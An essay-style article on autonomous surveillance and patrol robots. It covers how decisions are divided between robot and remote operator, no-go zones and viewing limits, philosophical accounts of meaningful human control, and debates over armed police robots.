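# Human control and no-go zones for autonomous surveillance robots

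## Patrol robots, remote operators and the decisions divided between them

An autonomous surveillance robot, or patrol robot, moves through an area, senses it and reports what it finds, making at least some of its movements without a person steering. Property owners, security companies and police forces run them in car parks, offices, warehouses, stations and streets. Most roll on wheels, and some walk on four legs. The robot takes over part of a guard's work, mainly walking and looking. It sends the results to an operator, the person who steers it, supervises it or checks its alerts from a distance. The news outlet Proof News counted at least 21 security robot systems in the United States over the past decade, according to Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026).

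Patrol robots tend to be large and slow. One that monitored a New York subway station for half of 2023 weighed 400 pounds (about 180 kg), stood roughly five feet tall and had a button to press for help, according to the magazine *Governing*. The office robots described in *Robots are your new office security guard* (Kingson, 2023) are about as tall and move at three miles per hour, a walking pace. Their sensors detect more than a guard can see and hear. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari) lists cameras that turn and zoom, thermal cameras, microphones and radar. *Drones and Robots*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, adds number-plate readers and devices that pick up the wifi signals of passing phones.

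Some patrol robots do not look like guards. The Viabot One sweeps litter from large commercial properties. It navigates with cameras, depth sensors and lidar, which measures distance by laser, and the company uses the same sensors to flag loitering to human staff, according to Stan (2026), *Viabot's sweeping robot is also a surveillance platform*. Robots must sense their surroundings to navigate, so a cleaning or delivery robot may need little more than new software to become a patrol robot.

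### An ordinary shift

Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, from a student project on Knightscope's robots, uses a design scenario to show how the designers want a security officer's shift to go. The officer arrives in the morning at the control centre of a large computing site, opens a dashboard and picks a saved mission plan, which is a set of points that the robot must pass. The officer can edit the points by hand or accept others that AI software suggests. The software then draws a path through all of them, using only lanes that someone has marked in advance as open to robots. The robot then sets off, streaming video.

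During the patrol, the software searches data from the robot and from fixed sensor towers for anomalies, such as a person lying down, loitering or trespassing. When it detects one, it marks the spot and immediately redirects the robot there. As the robot arrives, the officer's screen switches to the live camera. If the emergency is real, the officer confirms it, takes over and notifies the police and the operations centre, while the robot stays and keeps filming. If it is a false alarm, such as people playing frisbee in the scenario's example, the officer dismisses the alert. In both cases, the robot resumes its route only after the officer clicks a button to release it.

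The software picks out a person and drives a robot up to them before the officer has anything to decide. The robot therefore approaches the frisbee players whatever the officer thinks of the alert.

Real services differ in how people monitor the robots. The indoor robots in Kingson's account roam corridors at night, looking for propped-open doors or unusual motion, and report to a call centre with human staff. Employees can also tap the robot's screen to bring up a specialist. Viabot told Stan that its alerts are event-triggered and that no one keeps a constant watch. An operator who looks only when an alert comes in can recognise a false alarm but can't catch an event the software missed, which someone watching the stream all night might notice.

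Remote operation depends on a data link. Poor connectivity can shorten the distance from which an operator can control a four-legged robot, and some models have no two-way speech, according to the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center's *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*. The operator of a robot without two-way speech could see an injured person but be unable to answer them.

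### Degrees of control

In tele-operation, a person directly controls the robot's movements or speech from a distance. Bomb-disposal robots mostly work this way. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* notes that the operator perceives the robot's surroundings only through its sensors and a display. A badly aimed camera or a delay in the link therefore limits what the operator can know. Direct control lets a person react quickly to something new, but it requires constant attention to one machine.

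In assisted tele-operation, a person steers the robot and software makes small corrections. For example, if the operator drives towards a wall, the robot stops short of it, and if the operator selects an object, the robot helps to grip it.

Under supervisory control, the robot carries out a task itself while a person monitors it and can override it. For example, the operator sends the robot to the north gate, watches it go and changes the destination if something else comes up. Because the operator doesn't have to steer, some scholars cited by Isaacs and colleagues expect a single officer to supervise dozens of robots. But an officer can't watch each of that many robots, so supervision starts to merge into the next degree.

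Under executive control, a person sets a general goal, such as "patrol this site", and the robot works out the rest. Some robots can patrol this way without human supervision, but they still depend on decisions people made earlier. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* places the Mars rovers at the far end of its own scale. Their operators write a program each day that covers a full day of autonomous work. A saved patrol plan works in much the same way, except that its authors may have written it months ago and since changed jobs.

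One robot can pass through all these degrees of control in a night. *Intro to Robotic Perimeter Security*, written by Hodgens for Asylon, a company that runs security robots for its clients, lists three uses for the same machine: a routine tour of doors, gates and locks, a response to an alarm, and an ad hoc mission whenever someone wants a look. The alarm response can follow a program or switch to direct tele-operation. Suppose the robot starts its tour at eleven under executive control. At one o'clock a fence alarm sounds, and an operator sends the robot to the fence and follows its progress, which is supervisory control. There is something behind a parked van, so the operator takes the controls and steers around it while the software prevents a collision. For the last metre the operator switches that help off and controls the robot by plain tele-operation.

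A robot can also have different degrees of autonomy for different functions at the same time. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) describes the Chinese AnBot as patrolling independently but using its mechanical arm to grab people, or its electric riot-control tool, only on a remote operator's command. The AnBot is therefore autonomous in its driving but not in its use of force. It is more useful to ask who decides in each part of the robot's work than whether the robot as a whole is autonomous.

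### Six decisions

A delegated decision is a choice that a person or institution leaves to the machine. A patrol involves six choices that someone either makes or delegates.

1. Where to patrol, which covers the site, the hours and the route. In the Carnegie Mellon scenario the officer picks the route. Asylon advertises software that takes over part of this choice: when an alarm goes off, the software sends a drone or a ground robot to it "before a human ever has to act", under rules that the client can configure.
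2. How to move. A shopping trolley blocks the lane, and the robot goes round it or waits.
3. What to record or analyse. The robot needs its cameras to steer. Whether it also stores the footage, or runs a number-plate reader over every parked car, is a separate choice, and someone can make it long before the shift begins.
4. Whom or what to flag. SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope Security Operations Center (KSOC)* (2020) lists alerts for suspicious vehicles or devices, persons of interest, unusual heat and parking violations. Heat is a measurement. "Suspicious" is a judgement, and somebody has to turn it into a rule that software can apply, for instance that a vehicle has circled the site three times.
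5. What to say to people. An employee taps the screen to report that someone in the office is making her uncomfortable, and a specialist at the call centre decides how to answer. A recorded announcement would delegate that reply to the machine.
6. Whether to intervene. The officer who confirms an alert and notifies the police makes this decision. So does the AnBot's operator in ordering the arm to grab someone, with far more at stake for the person in front of it.

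The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, proposes in *Accountability* that human operators decide where a police robot patrols and how it interacts with people, and that the system log their commands automatically. The proposals would allow an algorithm to help choose the area as long as a person stays involved, and would allow obstacle avoidance to be fully automatic. Only a human could hold a conversation through the robot, and that person would have to begin by giving their name and agency, though general announcements in an emergency are exempt.

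This division is sensible because people make the choices that affect other people, while the robot handles routine obstacles such as shopping trolleys. But the proposals require a "reasonable degree of control" and leave it to policymakers and courts to define it, so it is unclear whether an officer who approves forty suggested routes with one click would qualify. Another weakness is that the proposals address police agencies, while many patrol robots work for private owners.

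### Three kinds of limit

Dividing decisions between the robot and its operator determines who chooses, while a limit removes an option for everyone, or for everyone without special permission. A no-go zone is a place a robot may not enter. A viewing limit restricts what it may look at, record or analyse, wherever it is. An off-limits task is one it may not perform, or may perform only under direct human control.

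The ACLU of Florida, a civil-liberties group, recommends that police keep ground robots off private property unless an officer would have a legal right to be there. Police should also need a warrant for robot surveillance wherever they would need one for electronic surveillance, and should never use robots to apply force to people, even a nudge. The Policing Project's *Search* proposals also treat entry and surveillance separately, because a thermal camera can search a building from outside. They forbid police to use a robot to frisk anyone, except to prevent imminent death or injury. The Policing Project also calls for a moratorium on the use of force by robots, whether with lethal or less-lethal weapons.

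Most of these limits have exceptions for warrants, emergencies or imminent danger. Someone has to judge whether an exception applies, so these limits still require human decisions, but rarer and more serious ones.

Of the three, a no-go zone is the easiest to express in software. A geofence is a software boundary that a robot is meant not to cross. The marked lanes in the Carnegie Mellon design work the other way, closing everything except the lanes. But a geofence governs only the robot's position. A robot in a permitted lane thirty metres from a block of flats could turn its camera, zoom in on a lit window and film a resident in her kitchen without breaching the geofence, even though any worthwhile limit on viewing would forbid it. Isaacs and colleagues raise this worry about drones, whose zoom lenses may let police see through a window or door far into a home. Protecting the resident takes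 a separate rule about where the camera may point, how far it may zoom, or what the system may store.

### A person standing still in a car park

In a hypothetical example, a security company runs a patrol robot at night in a public car park for the town that owns it. A block of flats runs along one side, with windows close to the nearest bays, and a clinic on the other side has a door that opens onto the car park. The robot drives the lanes under executive control, and a geofence keeps it off the forecourt of the flats and the clinic's ramp. It carries a zoom camera, a thermal camera, a number-plate reader, a microphone and a speaker. The operator sits in another city, covers several sites and looks at the video only when an alert comes in.

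A person is standing still near the clinic wall. After five minutes the software classes this as loitering, stops the robot ten metres away and sends the operator a picture and a location. The person may be choosing a car to break into, waiting for a lift, too ill to walk on, or locked out of one of the flats, and the operator can't tell which from the picture.

The case is invented but close to current practice. Hodgens describes a robot that works at night in a public part of an Atlanta stadium complex while people monitor its video remotely, and the Viabot sweeper already flags loitering.

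The operator can dismiss the alert, look more closely, speak, or send a guard or the police. Dismissing it could leave a sick person out in the cold. Zooming in on the face could also capture the lit windows behind it. Speaking through the robot at that hour might reassure the person or frighten them, and sending the police would be excessive if the person has only lost their keys. The number-plate reader has also been logging the cars outside the clinic all night, and the operator's response to this alert will not affect those records. Isaacs and colleagues warn that such records, built up over time, can show where people receive medical treatment.

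The operator really makes only two of the six decisions, what to say and whether to intervene. The town and the company chose the site, the hours, the sensors and the five-minute rule. The software drove the robot and applied the rule to this person. If the rule is bad, the operator can correct for it only one alert at a time. Philosophers use the term "meaningful human control" for the requirement that people shape what a machine does and fairly bear responsibility for it. In this car park, meeting that requirement depends at least as much on the people who wrote the rule as on the operator who answers the alert.

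## Philosophical accounts of meaningful human control, applied to surveillance

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in 2013 and argued that international law should require such control over every individual attack. Roff and Moyes (2016) derive this demand from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats at United Nations talks. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control anything.

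Roff and Moyes admit that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the details are still open. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" with helping to bring opposing positions closer together in diplomacy. That ambiguity is less useful to a town drafting a contract for a patrol robot. Roff and Moyes offer an initial list of requirements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a person who can act in time, and people who will answer for the result.

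Two people in the car-park case, the operator and the planner, can help test the accounts that followed. The operator receives a picture of someone standing still by the clinic wall and confirms the alert in three seconds, and a guard sets out. The planner, who is asleep at the time, set the route and the five-minute loitering rule the week before.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out a philosophical theory of meaningful human control. It starts from the view of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees a reason to go into the street to help someone, but can't act on it, fails the first requirement. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second, because the reasons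 are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still defines meaningful control by the two conditions that result.

Under the tracking condition, a system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between those reasons and its behaviour. If the facts or the people's reasons changed in a way that mattered, the system's behaviour would have to change too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its pictures only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

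The loitering rule has the same defect. It measures how long someone stays still, so a sick person and a thief choosing a car both trigger it, while a thief who keeps walking does not. But the "system" in this theory includes its people, and an operator who studies the picture can supply the judgement the rule lacks. She probably can't do that in three seconds. The guard would have tried to find out whether the person was ill, locked out or looking for a car to break into, so the system fails to track the town's reasons for having a patrol. Three seconds is sometimes enough, for example to recognise a game of frisbee. The company could test whether the operator has enough time by mixing staged alerts into a shift and checking whether her responses vary with what the pictures show.

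*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains that classic control theory concerns the causal link between a controller and a machine, whereas tracking concerns whether the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons and goals. An operator with a joystick and an override button has a lot of causal control but can still fail the tracking condition.

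The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because nobody has both kinds of understanding. The same could easily happen in the car park. An engineer knows that the loitering detector does little more than time how long people stay, and assumes that operators will sort out the rest. The operator knows that she is responsible for sending the guard, but believes that the software has detected suspicious behaviour.

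The sleeping planner could meet the tracing condition, because a person can be responsible for an outcome through an earlier decision, as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because he decided to drink. Writers on weapons disagree about how long before an attack humans can exercise control. Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch, while Asaro and others want a human decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control needn't be close in time or space, but deny that following a procedure guarantees it. A commander may be unable to assess everything the procedure covers, and may not feel that the machine's actions are his own. So the planner can meet the condition while asleep if she has watched the robot work at night, knows what the five-minute rule measures and expects to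 answer for what the robot does, but not if she just accepted the default settings.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. In their example, a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is culpable. By the same logic, a town that wanted a list of the clinic's visitors and sent a robot to read their number plates would have meaningful control over that robot. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant, so it can include the visitors' reasons, but someone has to argue for including them.

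Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that even when people agree on the relevant reasons, those reasons may not favour a single course of action. The person by the wall may need help and may also want to be left alone. If neither consideration outweighs the other, there is no one correct response for the system to track. Kozlovski writes about software that advises human decision-makers, such as VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of repeated gender-based violence. He also distinguishes being open to blame from being able to explain a decision. The three-second operator could easily be blamed for a guard who frightened a sick man, and her only explanation would be that an alert came up.

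### From conditions to design requirements

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can work towards. The first is a "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the conditions in which an automated car can drive safely, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which a system ought to operate. A patrol robot can climb the clinic's ramp at night, but the town may decide that it shouldn't. They suggest geofencing for the physical boundary and borrow envelope protection from aviation, where it blocks any pilot command that would take the aircraft outside its limits. On a patrol robot, the equivalent could be a camera that won't zoom in on a bedroom window, whoever is operating it.

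Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the related point that if an automated car can't deal safely with cyclists, planners can give it a separate lane. A no-go zone similarly keeps a robot with poor judgement out of situations that demand good judgement. The person who draws the zone on the map is therefore exercising human control over the robot. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn, however, that moral boundaries stay blurred because people disagree about them, so people must still decide when to depart from them.

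The second property is that the people and the software represent the task and each other's limits in compatible ways. In the car park they don't, because the software classifies five minutes without movement as "loitering", while the operator takes the word to mean something like "up to no good".

Third, responsibility must not exceed authority, and authority must not exceed ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. Similarly, the three-second operator has the authority to dismiss the alert, but with one picture and several sites to cover, she may lack the ability to judge it. If so, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided how many sites she covers.

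The fourth property is a link in both directions between human decisions and the machine's actions. People must be aware of their responsibility when they decide, and an investigator must later be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions behind it. This requires logs of design and policy choices as well as operational ones. The Policing Project proposes logging operators' commands, but those logs would not show who set the loitering rule at five minutes or why.

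### Direct control, indirect control and instructions given in advance

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides human control into two types. Direct control concerns how far the system depends on a person, for instance whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the system's performance, which they establish through design and testing. The distinction comes from American policy on weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control". An American delegation told the United Nations talks that an operator who approves recommended strikes by reflexively pressing a button exercises little judgement, and that automation can sometimes carry out a judgement people made earlier.

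An override button gives people direct control over a patrol robot, and tests before deployment give them indirect control. Indirect control is limited by what the tests measure. For example, a loitering detector could time people perfectly in every trial and still be useless for finding thieves.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) develops an approach to control through instructions given in advance. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Responsible people would write an "advance control directive" setting out what an autonomous system may do in future situations. They would decide without time pressure, after working with the system in trials and simulations. Investigators could also check the written terms after an incident.

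Devitt considers situations where machines act too fast for people to follow, and others where so little happens that people stop paying attention, as in long undersea surveillance. For the slow situations, she suggests speeding up the simulation so that planners can follow the system's decisions at a human pace. The car park is one of these. Before approving the five-minute rule, the planner could replay a month of nights in an afternoon to see everyone it would have flagged, and might find that nearly all of them were waiting for a lift.

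The medical comparison fails on consent because a patient signs an advance directive about her own body, whereas the planner signs one that affects strangers. The planner's directive can establish who is responsible for the robot, but it can't show that the people in the car park consented.

### Separate jobs for human control

According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, human control over weapons is meaningful only if it serves three purposes. The human must act as a "fail-safe actor" who prevents errors that a machine would make and a person would notice, such as mistaking a turtle for a rifle. The human must also be an "accountability attractor", so that someone can be held legally responsible for a crime. Finally, the human must be a "moral agency enactor", who ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives, bodies and property.

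How much control this takes depends on what the weapon is doing, where, and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale of five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program does everything after activation.

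They would require the first or second level by default. States could agree on exceptions at the third and fourth levels through "if-then" rules, but the fifth level is incompatible with meaningful control. Such a rule might let a patrol robot check a locked gate in a closed yard under supervision alone, but require an operator to decide whether it approaches a person in a public place.

The three-second operator is at the third level of this scale because nothing happens without her approval, but she does the three jobs poorly. She is unlikely to catch a mistake. She will be held accountable, though she won't deserve much of that accountability. She is also only nominally the moral agent behind the decision to send a guard.

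The planner also does worse than she did under tracing. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss "boxed autonomy", where people set limits in advance and the machine acts within them. They think this is insufficient unless the limits on space and time are tight enough that each decision reliably traces back to a person. Their borderline case is the British Brimstone missile, which can search for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn. An earlier version worked only this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let people select the targets.

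A plan for a whole night in a public car park covers a large area and many hours, and the planner can't know who will walk in. Her plan may be enough for steering around parked cars, where little depends on who is there, but it is a weak basis for sending the robot up to a particular person, because the relevant facts didn't exist when she made the plan last week.

### The Dutch robot-dog study

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, tried out these ideas with soldiers for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They imagined a four-legged robot like Boston Dynamics' Spot, with cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers but no weapons. They assumed it would have the abilities they expected of such robots in about eight years, so it could work without continuous supervision but couldn't cope with surprises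 as a person can.

The scenario is set in an invented country, Maresland, where an explosion has hit a block of flats. There are two teams, each with three soldiers and five robots. One searches for victims, and the other covertly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. In different versions of the scenario, a robot works in or out of sight, searches a house semi-autonomously, helps to sort the injured by urgency, or loses its data link.

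Eight soldiers walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality. A week later they returned for a workshop to discuss which values were at stake and how they conflicted. Some said control mattered to them but they didn't want to approve many of the robot's activities. Soldiers also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. In the workshop they insisted that robots should only assist and that people should remain responsible. They also pointed out that a robot with its camera at 70 cm could miss things a standing person would see.

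From this, van Diggelen and colleagues drew requirements for the next design. The robot should work close to soldiers, keep them aware of its location and activities, limit how much it communicates, and be able to carry out, at the right time, instructions that people prepared for foreseeable deviations. To keep the workload down, they suggest more "prior control", meaning decisions that people make before a moral problem arises, as opposed to "real-time control", which people exercise during the problem. People have more time to think under prior control but more information under real-time control, so van Diggelen and colleagues usually want both.

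They illustrate both kinds of control with a surveillance drone. Under real-time control, the drone flies low until a human monitor notices civilians. The monitor then weighs their privacy against the value of a thorough inspection and may send the drone higher. Under prior control, someone decides before the mission that the drone must not fly low over civilians. In a third design, the software detects morally sensitive situations and hands the decision to a person. The car-park robot could similarly stop and ask whenever it detects a motionless person, though this would again produce many alerts for somebody to approve.

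The study provides design ideas but can't establish that any of them works, because eight soldiers reacted to an imagined robot and the researchers didn't compare different forms of control. Only soldiers took part in the workshop. Residents of a searched building might have ranked privacy differently and disliked a robot that soldiers found reassuringly easy to follow.

### When the person in charge has little control

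Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that human control can weaken even while a person formally keeps it. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which detect and can shoot down aircraft and missiles, and examined failures involving four of them. They found that over decades operators moved from active control to passive supervision, in roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex". Control became meaningless in some decisions because their speed and complexity left operators no real chance to deliberate. It also lost meaning over time, as each new automated function reduced what people expected human control to include and armed forces came to treat the smaller role as normal.

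One of the failures occurred in January 2020, when an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 with 176 people on board. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, had been warned of incoming cruise missiles, and couldn't get a request for authorisation through to their superiors. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, so the case isn't simple evidence against automation, but it shows that a person can make the final decision under conditions that make a good decision very unlikely. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in only 11 engagements, killing three crew members.

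Bode and Watts therefore want control at the moment of use. They require the operator to understand how the system makes its decisions and where it goes wrong, to understand the situation adequately, and to be able to question the machine's output. The three-second operator may well fail to meet all three conditions. In Bode and Watts's view, the planner cannot make up for this, because control at earlier stages is no substitute for control at the moment of use.

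Other accounts would limit this objection. Van Diggelen and colleagues point to Goalkeeper, a naval gun system whose autonomous mode is for open water and fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept supervision with a veto for certain defenses that target missiles and shells rather than people. But they also warn that supervising faster and faster offensive weapons would leave only an illusion of control. Careful limits on use don't fully answer Bode and Watts, who found these problems in systems that already operated under controlled conditions.

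*Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests another response, which is to reduce the speed or scope of autonomous decisions to match what human supervisors can handle. This is difficult when a missile is approaching but easy in a car park, where the robot moves at walking pace and can wait. The operator has three seconds because of staffing and targets, which the company can change to give her more time.

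It could also change her role. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who monitors a system and has real power to intervene may oversee it better than someone who must click "approve" on every decision. A later section covers experiments on operators that are relevant to when people can monitor well.

Gradual decay of human control is harder for a patrol company to avoid. Suppose the company adds one site to an operator's screen each quarter, and her average decision time falls from forty seconds to three over two years. No single addition would look like the removal of human control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how air traffic controllers intervene in real time while supervisors monitor the tools and the controllers' workload over a whole shift. A patrol supervisor with the same duties could notice the falling decision times and remove sites from the operator's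 screen.

### When the harm is being watched

These accounts extend fairly easily to surveillance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven name freedom and privacy among the rights that call for human control outside war, and van Diggelen and colleagues count any decision that affects human values, including privacy, as a moral decision. But surveillance harms people differently than weapons do, which changes where control is needed.

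An operator who approves a missile strike decides before anyone gets hurt, but in the car park, the cameras and the number-plate reader have already recorded people by the time the operator receives an alert. Bode and Watts's preference for control at the moment of use therefore fits the decision to send a guard, but not the decision to record. Control over recording has to come from the planner, or from a default that keeps a sensor off until an operator has a reason to turn it on.

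Checking also has a drawback in surveillance that it lacks in targeting, where a second look may save the person's life. Looking again through a surveillance camera is more surveillance, so more human control can mean less privacy, as when the operator zooms in to find out whether the person by the wall is ill. The operator could first ask through the speaker, or use the thermal camera, which shows less of who the person is. The monitor who sends the drone higher when civilians appear is a useful model because that person uses control to see less.

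Much of the harm also comes from accumulating records that are trivial individually, such as the number plates outside the clinic. No operator decided to reveal who goes there for treatment, so examining the operators' decisions will not identify the person responsible. Tracing has to lead to whoever decided how long to keep the records and who may search them.

A surveillance mistake is usually easier to reverse than an attack, which is an argument for lighter control over individual alerts than Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept over strikes. A guard can apologise for disturbing someone, and the company can delete a recording if nobody has copied it. But the person by the clinic wall can ask for deletion only if somebody tells them the recording exists.

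## Ethical arguments about tasks a patrol robot should not perform

Giving an operator better control over a task doesn't settle whether a robot should perform it. Even if the operator in the car park had ten minutes for every alert and a perfect view of the clinic wall, many people would object to letting her fire a Taser through the robot. Most arguments about off-limits tasks concern police use of force. Stopping people, talking to them and enforcing minor rules have attracted less attention, although a patrol robot is far more likely to do those things than to shoot anyone.

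### Armed robots since Dallas

On 7 July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers, wounded several other people and barricaded himself in a parking garage. Sinclair (2018) recounts in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* that officers attached a pound of C4 explosive to a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it into the garage and detonated the charge. Dallas police became the first to kill a suspect with a robot, according to Har and Lauer (2022) in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*. A grand jury later ruled the decision justified.

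Two Californian police departments sought permission for robots that could use force. Oakland's police dropped the plan in October 2022. San Francisco's supervisors approved lethal force by robots in certain circumstances late that year, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had called the policy "a spectacularly dangerous idea". After a public backlash, the supervisors withdrew the approval and banned such uses.

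Companies were making similar decisions. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced in June 2022 that it would develop Taser-carrying drones as a response to mass shootings. Its AI Ethics Board rejected the proposal because American police lack effective oversight and the law often shields them from liability. Isaacs and colleagues report that Axon paused the work but did not rule it out. Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged in 2022 not to weaponise their robots and to review how customers intended to use them. The pledge does not bind other makers, and one of them, Ghost Robotics, has demonstrated a robot carrying a gun.

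Since then, police have used robots for lesser force. In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, had a robot spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he ran out, the operators drove the robot onto him and pinned him down, according to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*. A Massachusetts bill against armed robots failed even though Boston Dynamics supported it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill, arguing that police need to "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force".

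In November 2026 Axon agreed to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S.*). If Axon revives the Taser drone, it will already have police customers. Later that month, Guariglia of EFF wrote that people across the country were realising that no laws protected them from armed police robots (Guariglia, 2026, *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*).

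### Remote force

EFF opposes all armed police robots, whether a person or software controls them and whether they carry bullets or tear gas. Its main worry is that one exception will lead to others. Police acquired cell-site simulators, which trick phones into revealing their location, in the name of fighting terrorism, and later used them to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. EFF expects the use of armed robots to spread to protests and petty crime in the same way, so it would forbid even the Dallas bomb. It also expects hackers to try to take control of the robots.

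Opponents of a total ban point to emergencies. Soon after the Dallas killing, the ACLU wrote that killing by remote control might be appropriate in extraordinary situations where lethal force is justified. A comment published by the Future of Life Institute compared the command that set off the bomb to a sniper pulling a trigger, because a person decides in both cases and the lines of legal liability are the same. The ACLU of Florida recommends a much stricter rule that forbids even a nudge.

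This dispute depends largely on whether police would reserve armed robots for emergencies. According to *Force*, which sets out Policing Project's proposed rules, American police had not used a robot for lethal force since Dallas. This is only weak evidence against EFF's prediction, because San Francisco withdrew its permission almost at once and there is little experience of what a department does over several years when it is allowed to arm robots.

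Isaacs and colleagues see a strong case for never arming police robots, but they expect some places to do it anyway and propose four conditions. Because operators are safe, they should face strong requirements to de-escalate before using force. Lawmakers might allow robotic force only where it replaces lethal force with something less lethal. The weapon should stay locked until a supervisor approves its use and certifies that the use complies with the guidelines. Finally, every use should receive an independent, public review. The Dallas bomb would have failed the second condition. The Policing Project's later moratorium is stricter, and one version would last until a task force had studied the products, the safeguards and the views of the communities most likely to face these robots.

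Sinclair is more permissive. He argues that the more a robot decides for itself, the less lethal its weapons should be. He thinks a robot patrolling with a human partner may reasonably use force, including deadly force, if its operator makes the decision. The robot's cameras and microphones may make up for the senses the operator lacks, and she can ask the partner what is happening. But he would ban force from high-flying drones, and he would not let police robots patrol alone, except for discrete jobs such as analysing a crime scene under a human's supervision. Even his rules would therefore keep weapons off the car-park robot, which has no partner beside it and an operator in another city.

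Any prohibition also needs a definition of force. Officers attached a bomb to the Dallas robot, a bomb-disposal machine, while the Lubbock robot pinned a man under its own weight without using a weapon. A rule against mounting guns on robots would not cover the pinning. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) supported a New York City bill that covered effects as well as equipment, and the Policing Project would likewise forbid any use reasonably likely to injure someone. In June 2026 EFF asked lawmakers to cover "kinetic strikes", meaning blows from the machine itself.

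A definition based on effects leaves room for some useful interventions, such as taking a weapon from a dangerous person. Deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot with a claw to take a suspect's gun in 2016, and Sacramento deputies used a magnet on a drone to disarm someone, according to *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026).

### What distance does to an operator

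Both sides make claims about how distance affects the operator. In *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing*, Enemark (2021) examines a "tele-present officer", who uses force through a drone from somewhere safe. He judges this officer by three principles from UN standards on policing. Necessity means that police use force only if nothing milder would work. Proportionality means that the harm, including harm to bystanders, doesn't outweigh the threat. Precaution means planning an operation so that force is less likely to be needed.

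One hopeful claim is that officers are calmer when they are safe. Police have shot people who reached suddenly for a phone, because the officers feared a gun. An officer operating a robot remotely can wait to see what the person takes out. Enemark cites evidence from Northern Ireland, where the use of force fell drastically after police received body-length shields and fireproof overalls.

The opposing claim is that it is easier to hurt a person seen on a screen. Isaacs and colleagues warn of this dehumanisation and quote a military drone pilot who compared his job to a video game and said it could get "a little bloodthirsty". They also note that when several people watch the video and share in the decision, each may feel less responsible, although the group might also restrain a hot-tempered member.

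Neither piece of evidence comes from a situation much like operating a patrol robot. An officer behind a shield still stands in front of the crowd and sees faces, and the drone pilot is one man fighting a war. The claims can also both be true, because they concern different mistakes. Safety should reduce the shots that officers fire in panic, while detachment should increase the force that they choose calmly and could have avoided. The net effect would then depend on which mistake is more common, and on how often police send robots to scenes where they would otherwise have waited. Researchers could learn more than shields or drone pilots can show by staging the same confrontations for officers on the scene and officers at a screen, and counting both kinds of mistake.

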